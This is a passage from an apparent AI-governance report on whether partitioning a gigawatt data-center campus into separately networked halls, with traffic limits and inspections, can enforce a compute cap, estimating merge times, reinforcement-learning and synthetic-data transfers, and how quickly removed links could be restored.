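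The design adds a router that sends each incoming request to a random pod, and pods cannot contact each other directly. If an operator splits the model's layers among the pods, each intermediate result has to reach a pod that holds the next layers. Most results will arrive at the wrong pod, and the operator will have to send them again.

Lucid Computing combines these obstacles in a formula for the minimum slowdown:

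slowdown ≥ *τ* × 2(*S* − 1) × *b* / (*f* × *β*)

Here *τ* is the number of tokens per second that one rack could train on without restrictions, about 12,000. The operator splits the model into *S* stages. Each token crosses the *S* − 1 boundaries between stages twice, once forward and once backward, and each crossing takes *b* bytes. *f* is the share of pods that hold the right stage, and *β* is the limit in bytes per second.

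The formula gives the operator several advantages. The operator may use the racks' ordinary processor memory as well, which reduces the number of stages to 16 and makes *f* equal to 1/16. It may also compress each crossing from 32 kilobytes to 8. The result is

12,000 × 30 × 8,000 × 16 / 125,000,000 ≈ 370,

which Lucid Computing rounds down to at least 350. Its central estimates are between 1,000 and 10,000. As an example it uses a run of 40 trillion tokens, which the 5,100 racks of the reference campus could finish in about 8 days with a full fabric. With a slowdown of 370, they would need 8 years.

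The random router accounts for a factor of 16 in this result. If the operator chose which pods to put behind each router, it could give every pod behind one router the same stage, and no message would reach the wrong stage. The slowdown would then fall to about 25. Lucid Computing therefore wants inspectors to assign pods to routers at random and to reshuffle them regularly.

Nobody has built or attacked this design yet. The company has an interest in its success, and an AI research tool, which the brief calls "Claude/Fable Deep Research", produced the appendix with the calculations. The arithmetic is easy to repeat, but independent engineers still need to check the assumptions, especially how far an operator could compress the intermediate results.

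The design also protects only against models that are too big for a pod. At 8 bytes per parameter, a rack's GPU memory has room to train a model with up to 1.7 trillion parameters, or 3.8 trillion if the operator also uses the processor memory. Lucid Computing excludes models that fit in a pod from its estimate but maintains that the router and the limit would still prevent pods from training them together efficiently. That is doubtful, because all the pods need the same merged update in low-communication training, so it hardly matters which pod a message reaches. For a 1.5-trillion-parameter model, a merge with the compression from Covenant-72B would take five and a half minutes at 1 Gbit/s. The number of replicas is probably a bigger obstacle. One hall would have 510, and the tests in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* used at most 16.

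### Why the protection fails in a hall

A hall of 510 racks can hold 7 to 14 replicas of a 60-trillion-parameter model. Traffic within a replica stays on the hall's fast fabric, so neither the limit nor the router affects it. Only the data for merges has to leave the hall, and low-communication methods keep that small.

The hall also has a much larger traffic allowance. The size of a merge depends on the model and not on how many chips train it, while customer traffic grows with every rack. If a compartment has *n* racks and the limit allows *r* bits per second for each, a merge of *N* parameters at *b* bits each takes

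*N* × *b* / (*n* × *r*) seconds.

The next table applies this to the 5-trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples, with 4 bits per parameter and 1.4 MB/s (11.2 Mbit/s) per rack for text customers. The second column counts only GPU memory, at 8 bytes per parameter.

| Compartment | Largest model it could train alone | Limit that text customers need | Time for one merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rack | 1.7 trillion parameters | 11 Mbit/s | 21 days |
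| 10 racks | 17 trillion | 112 Mbit/s | 50 hours |
| 50 racks | 84 trillion | 560 Mbit/s | 10 hours |
| 510 racks (one hall) | 860 trillion | 5.7 Gbit/s | 58 minutes |

A single rack has two protections against a joint run: it can't hold the model, and each merge would take three weeks. Ten racks can hold the model, so only the low traffic limit protects against a joint run. A hall has neither protection. Its limit of 5.7 Gbit/s is close to the 8 Gbit/s that two halls need to merge every 500 steps, and they could stay within it by merging every 700 steps. With the compression from Covenant-72B, they could merge every 39 steps.

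Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across the United States using 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which it notes existing internet connections between data centers can more or less provide. An inspector would be allowing each hall at least that much traffic to serve its customers, though the model in that run was far smaller.

The looser rule of 1 Gbit/s per rack would be useless at this size, because it would allow a hall 510 Gbit/s, enough to merge the 5-trillion-parameter model in 39 seconds and the 60-trillion-parameter model in 8 minutes.

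### What customers would lose under a lower limit

The estimate of 5.7 Gbit/s assumes that the hall sends only bare tokens, but commercial services wrap each token in a lot of extra text. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts a typical streaming format at about 250 bytes per output token. On that basis, 256 H100-class GPUs produce 0.77 Gbit/s. At the same rate per GPU, a reference hall would need about 110 Gbit/s. Most of this traffic is avoidable, since the hall could send bare tokens to a server outside the compartment that adds the extra text.

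On the other hand, few halls would ever have enough customers to fill 5.7 Gbit/s with bare tokens. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports that Google's models process over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products. At two bytes each, that is about 20 Gbit/s for the whole company, while ten reference halls at full capacity would need 57 Gbit/s. An inspector could reasonably ask for a limit based on a hall's actual traffic, but the operator would want room to grow.

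The table below shows what several traffic limits would mean for one hall. The merge times are for two halls and 5 trillion parameters, first with 4 bits per parameter and then with Covenant-72B's compression.

| Limit for the whole hall | One merge, 4 bits | One merge, 0.22 bits | What the hall could still offer customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 231 days | 13 days | Practically nothing |
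| 100 Mbit/s | 2.3 days | 3 hours | 2% of its text capacity |
| 1 Gbit/s | 5.6 hours | 18 minutes | 18% of its text capacity |
| 5.7 Gbit/s | 58 minutes | 3 minutes | All its text capacity, as bare tokens |
| 110 Gbit/s | 3 minutes | 10 seconds | Text in the usual format |
| 510 Gbit/s | 39 seconds | 2 seconds | Text and images |

If each step takes 5 seconds, 18 minutes is about 220 steps, which is within the range researchers have tested on small models. Three hours is about 2,200 steps. Quality fell slightly at 1,000 steps in the first DiLoCo experiments, so 2,200 might do noticeable harm, but nobody knows how a model with trillions of parameters would respond. An inspector who wanted some confidence would need a limit of around 100 Mbit/s or less. The owner would have to leave 98% of the hall's text capacity idle, even though the building could otherwise earn about $300 million a month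 in rent.

Separate limits on incoming and outgoing data would help, because models take in much more text than they produce, while a hall has to send out its own changes to contribute to a joint run. If each rack produces 100,000 tokens per second, as Lucid Computing estimates, all the answers from a hall take up only 0.8 Gbit/s. The outgoing limit could therefore be a seventh of 5.7 Gbit/s without affecting text customers, and a strongly compressed merge would take 22 minutes instead of 3.

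Compressing the text would lower the limit further. Scher and Thiergart think tokens could probably shrink to less than one bit each. The outgoing limit could then be about 50 Mbit/s, and a merge would take six hours, or 4,300 steps. This is the best case for a limit on a whole hall, but compression that strong requires a language model at both ends of the link to predict the text, and the hall could no longer send images. Better compression of training data would also weaken the limit again, while the customers' text could hardly shrink further.

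### What rack-sized pods would cost the owner

The alternative is to divide each hall into racks. This makes a joint run much harder, but it makes the hall less efficient at inference. Many services use some machines to read the prompt and others to write the answer, and the first group has to send its intermediate results, called the KV cache, to the second. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the cache is 0.27 to 1.3 gigabytes in the three models that *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) compares. Sending the largest of these takes 26 milliseconds at 400 Gbit/s. At 1 Gbit/s, sending the cache would take 2 to 10 seconds, depending on the model, so the operator would have to do both jobs inside the same rack.

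Dividing the campus into halls avoids this problem, unless the operator wants to read prompts in one hall and write answers in another. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) proposes this arrangement for separate data centers and calculates that one trillion-parameter model would need a dedicated link of about 170 Gbit/s. An inspector who approved such a link between two halls would be giving the operator almost exactly the bandwidth needed to merge a 5-trillion-parameter model across them every 24 steps.

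Lucid Computing's design would also change how engineers work, because a pod may only receive requests and return answers. When a model calls for a web search or a program, a machine outside the pod has to run it. Because each request goes to a random pod, the service has to resend the whole conversation each time, and the new pod has to process it again. Engineers could no longer debug software inside a pod or fine-tune a model there in the usual way.

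The limit would also slow the loading of new models. Loading 6 terabytes into a rack at 1 Gbit/s takes 13 hours, and every rack needs its own copy. Allowing a higher speed for these transfers would create a loophole, because a file of new parameters may be a legitimate update or the result of a merge. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that operators first put the file on a server the inspector trusts, so the inspector can confirm that the file is allowed.

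The biggest drawback of rack-sized pods is that the hall loses its own network fabric. An owner who offers to split a campus into ten halls expects to train models up to the cap in each one. Rack-sized pods would prevent that, so they suit an agreement that permits inference and little else.

An owner who wants to both serve customers and train models could use separate halls for each. Halls that serve customers would be divided into rack-sized pods, with a limit on each pod's traffic. Halls that train models would keep their network fabric but have no customers, so an inspector could restrict their outside connections to almost nothing. Training text is small enough to bring in on drives, and a finished model needs to leave the hall only once, under supervision.

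## What joint work needs almost no connection?

Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and research experiments mostly require halls to exchange text, finished models or a few numbers. Ten separated halls can do this work almost as well as ten connected ones, even under a traffic limit that stops them from pretraining a model together. Of all the parts of AI development, pretraining depends most on the links between halls.

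### Reinforcement learning across halls

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so the halls that do it need no contact with each other. If one hall of the reference campus did the training and nine produced attempts, the data would flow as follows:

1. The training hall sends the current model to the other nine.
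2. Those halls run many copies of the model, which make several attempts at each task.
3. A program scores each attempt, for example by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on a piece of code.
4. The nine halls send back the text and scores of the useful attempts.
5. The training hall updates the parameters and sends out the new version. Until it arrives, the other halls continue with the old one.

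Whether an attempt is useful depends on the other attempts at the same task. In a common method, the training program gives attempt *i* the weight

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (average score of the group),

where *r*ᵢ is its own score. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the scores.) If 4 of 16 attempts are right and a right answer scores 1, each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 fail, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from them, so the halls can discard them.

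*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a public run that worked this way. The startup Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model on one trusted cluster while contributors around the world generated attempts at problems. Each round used 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, drawn from a set of 285,000 in mathematics and coding. Sending the 62-gigabyte model to the contributors took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbit/s. In the version with shorter answers, enough checked attempts came back 22 minutes later. The training cluster also needed about 22 minutes per round, so it was rarely idle. The contributors did 4.5 times as much computation as the training cluster, or 82% of the total.

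The attempts always came from a slightly outdated model, because each new version took time to arrive. In earlier tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that a delay of up to four steps did no harm.

The quality of the final model is less clear. Jaghouar and colleagues report that it improved on QwQ-32B, the model they started from. Kryś and colleagues cite later benchmark results in which it seems to do worse, but they can't tell whether the cause was the distributed method or a broader flaw in how researchers do reinforcement learning. The run is therefore good evidence about how little data has to move, but weaker evidence about the quality of the resulting model.

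### Sending only what changed

The largest transfer in this scheme is the updated model, and sending it could be a serious obstacle if the model has trillions of parameters. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a way around this in *NeMo-DCR*, training on 32 GPUs in one Amazon cloud region and running attempts on 64 GPUs in another. Sending a full copy of a trillion-parameter model between the regions took 87.5 minutes.

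Most of that copy was redundant, because only 1% to 2% of the stored numbers change in a typical step. In the usual 16-bit format, neighboring values near 0.5 are about 0.004 apart, while one step of reinforcement learning moves a parameter by roughly a millionth. The training cluster tracks these tiny movements, but the rounded value stays the same until enough of them add up. Jiang and colleagues therefore sent only the changed values, and the receivers ended up with exactly the same model as a full copy would have given them. For the trillion-parameter model this took 150 to 300 seconds, even though the researchers had set the share of changed values at 3% and 5%, above anything they had measured.

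In a test with a 120-billion-parameter model, the compressed changes were between 2.4% and 3.8% of the size of the full model. A 5-trillion-parameter model takes up 10 terabytes at 16 bits, so the same share would be 240 to 380 gigabytes. A hall with the 5.7 Gbit/s connection needed to serve text customers could receive this in six to nine minutes.

That is short compared with the time a step takes. Jiang and colleagues cite figures for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, that imply almost four hours per step, with 87% of that time spent generating attempts. Even at 100 Mbit/s, roughly the limit that would give an inspector some confidence that the halls were not pretraining a model together, an update would take five to eight hours to arrive, or about two of Kimi K2's steps. Jaghouar and colleagues found that longer delays did no harm, although their test model was thousands of times smaller.

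A tighter limit on outgoing data wouldn't help much either. The nine halls that generate attempts receive parameters but send only text, at most about 0.8 Gbit/s each, the same as if they were answering customers. Only the training hall has to send parameters. At 0.8 Gbit/s, it could send one update in 40 to 63 minutes, and the other halls could pass it on.

These estimates assume that reinforcement learning changes as small a share of a larger model's parameters as it did in the models Jiang and colleagues tested. The same method would probably save much less communication in pretraining, where each step usually changes the parameters by a larger amount. A limit on communication therefore slows reinforcement learning less than it slows pretraining.

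### Synthetic data and specialist models

Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. A trillion tokens of it take up about 2 terabytes, and the halls that generate it don't have to synchronize with the hall that trains on it. Generating it doesn't require large machines either. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project generated synthetic data by splitting the model across scattered computers.

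Synthetic data can also pass between companies that have no agreement to work together. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, mention Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. MiniMax collected these exchanges as a user of the service, and even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, they would total only 260 gigabytes.

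The halls could also train specialists. All ten would start from the same model, and each would train its copy on a different subject, such as law, chemistry or one programming language. The operator could then average the copies or combine them into a mixture-of-experts model. The mixture would need a short final training run in one hall to train it to choose experts for each token. The operator could also keep the ten models separate and send each customer's question to the model trained on that subject. The halls would then never exchange parameters after the start.

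Merging only at the end is the extreme case of low-communication training, and by then the copies may have drifted too far apart for a simple average to work. Keeping them as separate experts within one model avoids some of this problem, but the combined model is larger and costs more to run. Specialists trained apart also can't learn from each other's subjects before the merge. There is little evidence that merging at the end works for very large models. Epoch AI mentions two research projects, learning@home and SPES, that place a model's experts on different machines, but neither shows that one merge at the end is enough for a model with trillions of parameters.

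The table shows how long one hall would need to receive each kind of data, for a model with 5 trillion parameters.

| What moves | Size | At 5.7 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reinforcement learning update, changes only | 240–380 GB | 6–9 minutes | 5–8 hours |
| A trillion tokens of synthetic data | 2 TB | 47 minutes | 1.9 days |
| A finished model at 4 bits | 2.5 TB | 58 minutes | 2.3 days |
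| A finished model at 16 bits | 10 TB | 3.9 hours | 9 days |

### Drives carried between halls

Everything in the table could also travel on a storage drive. At 4 bits per parameter, the 5-trillion-parameter model takes up 2.5 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Carrying that much data between two halls every day is equivalent to running a link continuously at 231 Mbit/s, more than twice the stricter limit in the table. An inspection plan therefore has to cover storage media entering and leaving each hall as well as cables, including the drives that legitimately bring in training text.

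Carrying drives between halls is a poor substitute for a network link in pretraining. If each step takes 5 seconds, halls that merge their copies of the model once a day would train separately for 17,280 steps between merges, far more than the 1,000 or so in the published DiLoCo experiments. Drives are much better suited to moving finished models and synthetic data, which aren't needed within the hour.

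### How much of a developer's computation fits in one hall

AI companies use most of their research and development computing for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models they never release, rather than for final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, and that final runs made up 9.6% of it. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies whose stock market filings cover parts of 2024 and 2025.

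The estimates have wide margins of error, and they measure spending, not operations. Final runs keep the chips busier than experiments do, so their share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending. There is no comparable figure for final runs in 2026, but research still dominates at Anthropic, which spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

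Experiments are easy to divide among halls. A researcher who wants to compare twenty training methods can start twenty small runs, and each hall only has to send out a table of results. Some experiments are too large for one hall, but there can't be many, since a reference hall has 36,700 GPUs.

Even complete training runs may fit in a single hall. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. One reference hall could do 10²⁶ operations in three weeks. The forum user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently, so the real time would be somewhat longer. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replies that the statement covers only "most" models and that the largest, Mythos and Fable,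 could have used more. If so, a partition would interfere with those few models, but each hall could still produce the others.

### What a partition still limits

Reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation both start from a capable pretrained model. If the traffic limit is low enough to prevent low-communication training, the campus can't pretrain a larger model than one hall can. In a given time, that hall can provide only a tenth of the computation that the connected campus could. The other nine halls can improve the model afterward, but they can't fully make up for the missing pretraining.

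The delay can be substantial. Suppose the owner used the whole campus for research and development and, like OpenAI in 2024, spent about a tenth of its computing on final runs. Those runs could take five weeks across all ten halls with the fabric in place, but would take a full year in a single hall. Governments could use the extra time to respond to a forbidden run before the model is finished.

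The engineering effort required provides weaker protection. Prime Intellect had to build software to distribute the model and check the contributors' work, but much of it was for catching cheating by strangers, and an owner with its own staff can leave that part out. Jiang and colleagues have published their software, about 7,000 lines of code, as part of an open-source Nvidia package. Negotiators could count on the engineering work to slow an operator for some months, but not for the whole duration of an agreement.

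Drafters of a compute cap have to take this kind of shared work into account:

- **The speed of a linked cluster.** A partition can satisfy this cap if the definition depends only on bandwidth, because ten halls that share a reinforcement learning run over slow links would still count as ten clusters. If the definition also covers chips networked to work together, as in MIRI's draft treaty, the shared run alone makes them one cluster.
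- **The operations in one training run.** A partition slows a violation of this cap but doesn't prevent one. The rule also has to specify whether it counts the computation that generates attempts and synthetic data. A rule that counted only the training cluster would have missed 82% of the computation in INTELLECT-2.
- **All computation for research.** A partition does no more to satisfy this cap than it does for a cap per facility.

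A cap on research computation may matter most if the aim is to slow AI progress in general. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers' ideas are worth little without the chips to test them, and uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

The formula implies that removing nine of the ten halls while keeping the same researchers would slow progress to 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of its former pace. Partitioning the campus would leave total research compute unchanged, so the pace would stay the same except for experiments too large for one hall. The exponents are rough assumptions, but any formula that depends only on total research compute gives the same answer for a partition.

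To enforce a cap on research, inspectors would need to know how each hall uses its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to see how AI companies allocate their computing power. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, AI-driven research took about 12% of its research and development compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The company made these estimates itself, whereas a treaty would need outsiders to check such figures in every hall.

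## How quickly could the links be restored?

An owner could probably get one link working between two halls within a day, even if a crew had thoroughly cut the old ones. Restoring thousands of links could take from an hour to several months, depending on what the crew removed and whether the owner still has the parts.

Three amounts of bandwidth between two halls matter here:

- One link of 400 or 800 Gbit/s is enough for low-communication training of a model with 5 trillion parameters.
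- Between 20 and 400 links of 800 Gbit/s are enough for synchronous training of the same model, depending on whether the halls send their gradients while they compute.
- About 7,500 links provide 6 Pbit/s, as in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt scenario. A reference hall had only about 4,100 links to the rest of the campus before the partition, so this target amounts to a better fabric than the original.

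Companies rarely publish how long it takes to restore such links, so most times below are estimates. They assume 20 technicians on duty around the clock, halls less than a kilometer apart, and five minutes to clean, plug in and check each connector.

### Cuts that a command can undo

The least invasive way to separate the halls is to disable the switch ports in software and leave every cable in place. An administrator can reverse this with a configuration change, which a script can apply to thousands of ports. The links should carry traffic again within minutes.

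Some networks also contain optical circuit switches, which use movable mirrors to steer light from one fiber to another. An operator could partition a campus by turning the mirrors so that no light passes between halls. *Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google uses these switches throughout its data center networks, and gives 10 to 20 milliseconds as the usual switching time of commercial models. Robotic patch panels, in which a machine moves the fiber plugs, take minutes per connection and make one connection at a time. If each connection took three minutes, a robot would need 20 hours to connect 400 links.

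Moving the mirrors takes very little of the time needed for a real reconfiguration. *Jupiter Evolving* reports that Google could reconfigure a network only three times as fast with optical switches as with patch panels. Google moves traffic off a link before changing it, then checks the cabling and tests for transmission errors. An owner reconnecting two separated halls could skip the first step, because the links between them carry no traffic. An hour is therefore a reasonable estimate, even for thousands of links.

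### Plugging cables and transceivers back in

Once the cables are unplugged, the owner has to send people to reconnect them. Google used to do such rewiring by hand every time it expanded a network. *Minimal Rewiring* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a realistic example in which technicians would have had to move 28,056 links, almost four times as many as the largest target here, in four stages. The paper's method reduces the number to 6,063. *Physical Deployability Matters* (Mogul and Wilkes, 2023) describes a later conversion at Google that took several hours of labor for each rack of optical switches. Mogul and Wilkes also calculate that an extra five minutes on each of 10,000 items adds about a week to a project.

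The work would be faster on a partitioned campus than these accounts suggest. Google's technicians were rewiring networks in use, so they had to work in stages to preserve most of the capacity, and a single cabling mistake could interrupt a service. A crew reconnecting idle links could do them all at once and fix the faulty ones later.

Each link has a connector at both ends, so at five minutes per connector, 400 links take 67 hours of labor, which 20 technicians could finish in under four hours. The 7,500 links take 1,250 hours of labor, or a little over two and a half days for the same crew. Testing and repairs might extend that to three to five days.

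If the crew also removed the transceivers, someone has to insert a new one at each end of every link. That might double the work, so the largest target would take about a week. This assumes the owner has 15,000 transceivers on hand.

### Rebuilding the switch layer

A deeper cut at a campus like Meta's Prometheus would remove the layer of switches that joins the halls, but this would do little to delay the two smaller targets. The switches inside each hall would still have the ports that connected to that layer, and a crew could run cables directly between the halls' ports, much as Meta directly connected its buildings in the network it used for Llama 4. To cause a longer delay, the crew removing the layer would have to take out those ports as well.

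The largest target does need new switches. Epoch AI estimates that each site would need about 240, at about $20,000 each, or $4.8 million in total. Two halls would therefore need $9.6 million worth, roughly what one hall earns in rent in a day. That excludes transceivers, which would add $30 million for 15,000 at an assumed $2,000 each. An owner with $15 billion of racks could clearly afford both.

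Sources differ on how long it takes to install such equipment. According to an NVIDIA press release reprinted by TechPowerUp (2024), xAI began training on its Colossus cluster 19 days after the first rack arrived, and the whole project took 122 days. Colossus then had about 100,000 GPUs and three layers of switches, so its builders had far more to install than a link between two halls. However, training may have begun before all the racks were in place, and the 19 days exclude the earlier work on the building. Urata and colleagues, by contrast, write that replacing a whole building's network the traditional way can take its capacity out of service for months, partly because technicians must first remove the old network.

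Two halls that already have working internal networks are closer to the Colossus case. The crew would have to rack, power, cable and configure the switches, but would not have to touch the GPUs. With all the parts on site, two to four weeks seems a fair estimate.

### Replacing the fiber and the ducts

Ordinary transceivers for distances of up to 3 kilometers need a pair of fibers for each link, so the 400 links need 800 fibers. Meta's *Building the Backbone of AI* (2026) describes how the company joined its data centers in New Albany, Ohio, with hundreds of cables that contain 864 or 1,728 fibers each. One of the smaller cables would be enough for the 400 links, and nine of the larger ones would be enough for 7,500.

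If the old ducts are still open, the crew can pull new cable through them. Meta bought its cable on reels of 16,000 and 26,000 feet (about 5 and 8 kilometers) so that each run could be installed without a mid-run splice. On a campus with halls a few hundred meters apart, one such reel would provide several cables.

Unless the cable arrives with connectors fitted, technicians must still splice them onto both ends, which can take longer than pulling the cable. They can splice 12 fibers at a time. If each group of 12 takes ten minutes, one team needs 24 hours for one end of a 1,728-fiber cable. At that rate, ten teams could finish both ends of all nine cables in about two days.

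Filling the ducts with concrete would force the owner to find another route, which can be slow. In New Albany, Meta dug trenches 14 to 20 feet deep along almost every road in a business park and laid 36 six-inch conduits in them, encased in concrete. The contract dates from late 2024, and the fiber for the first site was complete in early 2026. According to Meta, the hardest part of such a project is getting permission to dig.

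Two halls on private land need far fewer fibers than Meta's network, which has over 200,000 on a single path. Restoring 7,500 links would take 15,000 fibers, and the owner may not have to cross a public road. Epoch AI estimates that burying fiber costs $53,000 per kilometer, so a trench between neighboring halls would cost less than a technician's annual salary. The owner could also skip the trench and lay cable across the grass. One cable would provide enough fiber for synchronous training, and nine would provide enough for the largest target. Vehicles and weather could damage the cables, but an owner in a hurry could protect them with covers and bury them later.

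The closest precedent for reconnecting a divided campus is a project Meta carried out in 2023. The company emptied five neighboring data center buildings and turned them into one cluster of 129,000 H100 GPUs "in a matter of months" (Meta, 2025). Converge Digest's *AI Infrastructure Summit* (2025) reports that the work included digging new fiber trenches, quadrupling the network's capacity and designing robots to move racks. Reconnecting a partitioned campus would be a much smaller job because its GPUs are already in place.

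The following table gives estimates for each cut, assuming the owner has the parts. Each row includes the cuts above it where they apply. The 7,500-link column assumes enough ports for that many links. Restoring a reference hall's original 4,100 links would take a little over half as much labor.

| Deepest cut | One link | 20–400 links | 7,500 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ports disabled in software | Minutes | Minutes | Up to an hour |
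| Optical circuit switches reset | Minutes | Minutes | About an hour |
| Cables unplugged | Under an hour | 1–4 hours | 3–5 days |
| Transceivers removed | Under an hour | 1–8 hours | About a week |
| Switch layer removed | Under an hour | 1–8 hours | 2–4 weeks |
| Fiber pulled from the ducts | Several hours | 1–2 days | 3–5 weeks |
| Ducts filled, new cable on the ground | Several hours | 1–2 days | 3–5 weeks |
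| Ducts filled, new cable in a trench | Several days | 1–3 weeks | 1–4 months |

### Could a shortage of parts delay the owner?

An owner who had to order everything new in late 2026 might wait much longer. The network operator RETN warned in November that optical equipment takes 12 to 15 months to arrive, up from about three, and that some orders take 18 months or more. EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026) adds that the fiber shortage may last until at least 2028. RETN also blames a lack of skilled technicians, according to IT之家's *AI热潮推高光网络设备价格，有运营商等交付最久得等一年半* (2026). Shortages of memory and circuit boards affect switches too, as Jing (2026) reports in *Networking demand remains resilient, but component shortages threaten shipment schedules*.

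Lasers are the main bottleneck for transceivers. TrendForce's *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain* (2025) reports that Nvidia has reserved capacity at important laser suppliers and that delivery times now extend beyond 2027. Li's *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out* (2026) warns that a proposed American ban on new Chinese transceivers could also delay clusters before Western factories can replace the supply.

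Even so, a shortage that delays whole data centers may not delay an order this small. TrendForce expected the industry to ship nearly 63 million transceivers of 800 Gbit/s or more in 2026. At that rate, the 15,000 needed for the largest target are about two hours of world production. Some sellers also promise much faster delivery. Vitex's *800G OSFP DR8 transceivers and full cable portfolio shipping in 4-7 weeks* (2026) is an advertisement and may be optimistic. Its main 800 Gbit/s model reaches only 500 meters, but that is far enough to link two neighboring halls.

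The owner might not need to buy anything, because each hall already contains many suitable parts. Connecting a hall's GPUs to the first layer of switches takes the equivalent of about 18,400 links of 800 Gbit/s, which would contain nearly 37,000 transceivers if all were optical. Parts fail often, so a lawful operator has to keep spares. A 1% stock would give each hall about 370 transceivers, almost enough for its end of the 400 links. A hall without spares could take the 400 transceivers it needs from about 200 of its internal links.

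Operators deliberately make this kind of substitution easy. Mogul and Wilkes explain that companies prefer interchangeable parts so that a problem at one supplier doesn't stop a repair. They also explain that Meta uses the same switch chassis in every layer of its data center network. Some parts would still be unsuitable. For example, a transceiver that works between two racks may not have the range to reach another building.

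To supply 7,500 links from their own stock, the two halls would each have to give up a fifth of the links in that first layer, which would slow their training. But the owner has ten halls, and dismantling one could yield more than twice the 15,000 transceivers needed, along with hundreds of switches. The owner would then lose a tenth of the campus's computing power and spend perhaps a week or two on the dismantling, instead of waiting a year.

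Negotiators shouldn't rely on the current parts shortage to slow the restoration of links. Delivery times were about three months before the AI boom and could fall again during an agreement that lasts for years. The owner could also order parts long before deciding to break the agreement and describe the order as an upgrade to the networks inside the halls.

### Destroying or exporting the equipment

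An agreement could let the owner keep the removed equipment, or it could require its export or destruction. Storing the equipment in a warehouse on the campus adds almost nothing to the restoration time. If the same company controls it, moving it to another city might add a few days.

Exporting the equipment makes it hard to get back only if the buyer is independent of the seller. A company with data centers abroad could ship the equipment to one of them and later fly it back. Exported switches that once joined ten halls in one country could also join ten halls in another. If the buyer were the other party to the agreement, that party would gain networking capacity just as the seller gave it up.

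Destroying the equipment avoids both problems at a moderate price. The ten halls of the reference campus have about 41,000 links to the layer between them, which use about 82,000 transceivers. At $2,000 each, the transceivers are worth about $164 million, or about 1% of the cost of the racks. The roughly 95 switch chassis would add to that. The owner would also lose the chance to sell the equipment to waiting buyers.

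For that money, the other side gets a delay only if the owner is trying to restore the whole original fabric. An owner who wants one link, or even 400, can take the parts from inside the halls. Destroying the removed parts makes it harder to restore the original fabric without buying equipment or dismantling a hall, and an inspector is more likely to notice either of those than a delivery from the owner's own warehouse.

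### Is a deeper cut worth its cost?

If the cables, transceivers and switches between halls form a separate layer, a lawful operator can remove them without much loss, because traffic inside a hall doesn't pass through that layer and the GPUs can keep working. Removing them raises the time to restore 7,500 links from about an hour to several weeks. This is a good trade for both sides, and it makes disabling the links only in software look inadequate.

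A flat network like Microsoft's is more expensive to divide, because the crew would have to recable the shared switches and might have to shut down the GPUs during the work. A reference hall earns about $10 million a day, so stopping all ten for a week would cost about $700 million. Meta's engineers faced the same kind of loss when they cleared the company's five buildings. *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes Yee Jiun Song, Meta's vice president of engineering for infrastructure, as saying, "It's extremely expensive to take down data centers that are in production." An owner could reduce the cost by recabling one hall at a time or by dividing the network before the halls open.

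Pulling out the old fiber is risky. Mogul and Wilkes write that Google seldom removes old cables when it adds new ones, because a technician might pull the wrong cable or damage one beside it. Google instead makes its cable trays big enough for several generations of equipment. On a partitioned campus, a duct may also contain the fibers for fire alarms, cameras and customers' internet traffic, and the operator would have to identify all of these before removing anything. Removing the old fiber would delay synchronous training by only about a day, and the largest target by perhaps another week.

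Filling the ducts delays reconnection even less if the owner is willing to lay cable on the ground. It also removes spare capacity that operators value. Meta deliberately left some of its conduits in New Albany empty so that it could add fiber later without digging again. A lawful operator would have good reason to refuse to fill a duct that it needs for other purposes, but not a short, empty one between two halls. Filling that short duct would mainly make reconnection harder to hide, because a crew would have to lay a new cable across open ground instead of plugging one in indoors.

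## How could inspectors establish that no other link exists?

No inspection can prove that a gigawatt campus contains no hidden link, but inspectors could make it hard to install one without leaving evidence and hard to keep one for long. A single pair of fibers can carry enough data for two halls to train a model together, and a crew could usually connect it within a day.

Inspectors can best rule out other links by checking everything that crosses each hall's walls, floor and roof. An operator could run a cable to another hall from nearly any of the thousands of switch ports inside, so sealing only the ports that used to lead outside would achieve little. Any such cable has to leave the hall somewhere, so inspectors who know everything that crosses its boundary can mostly ignore the racks.

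### Drawings and ducts

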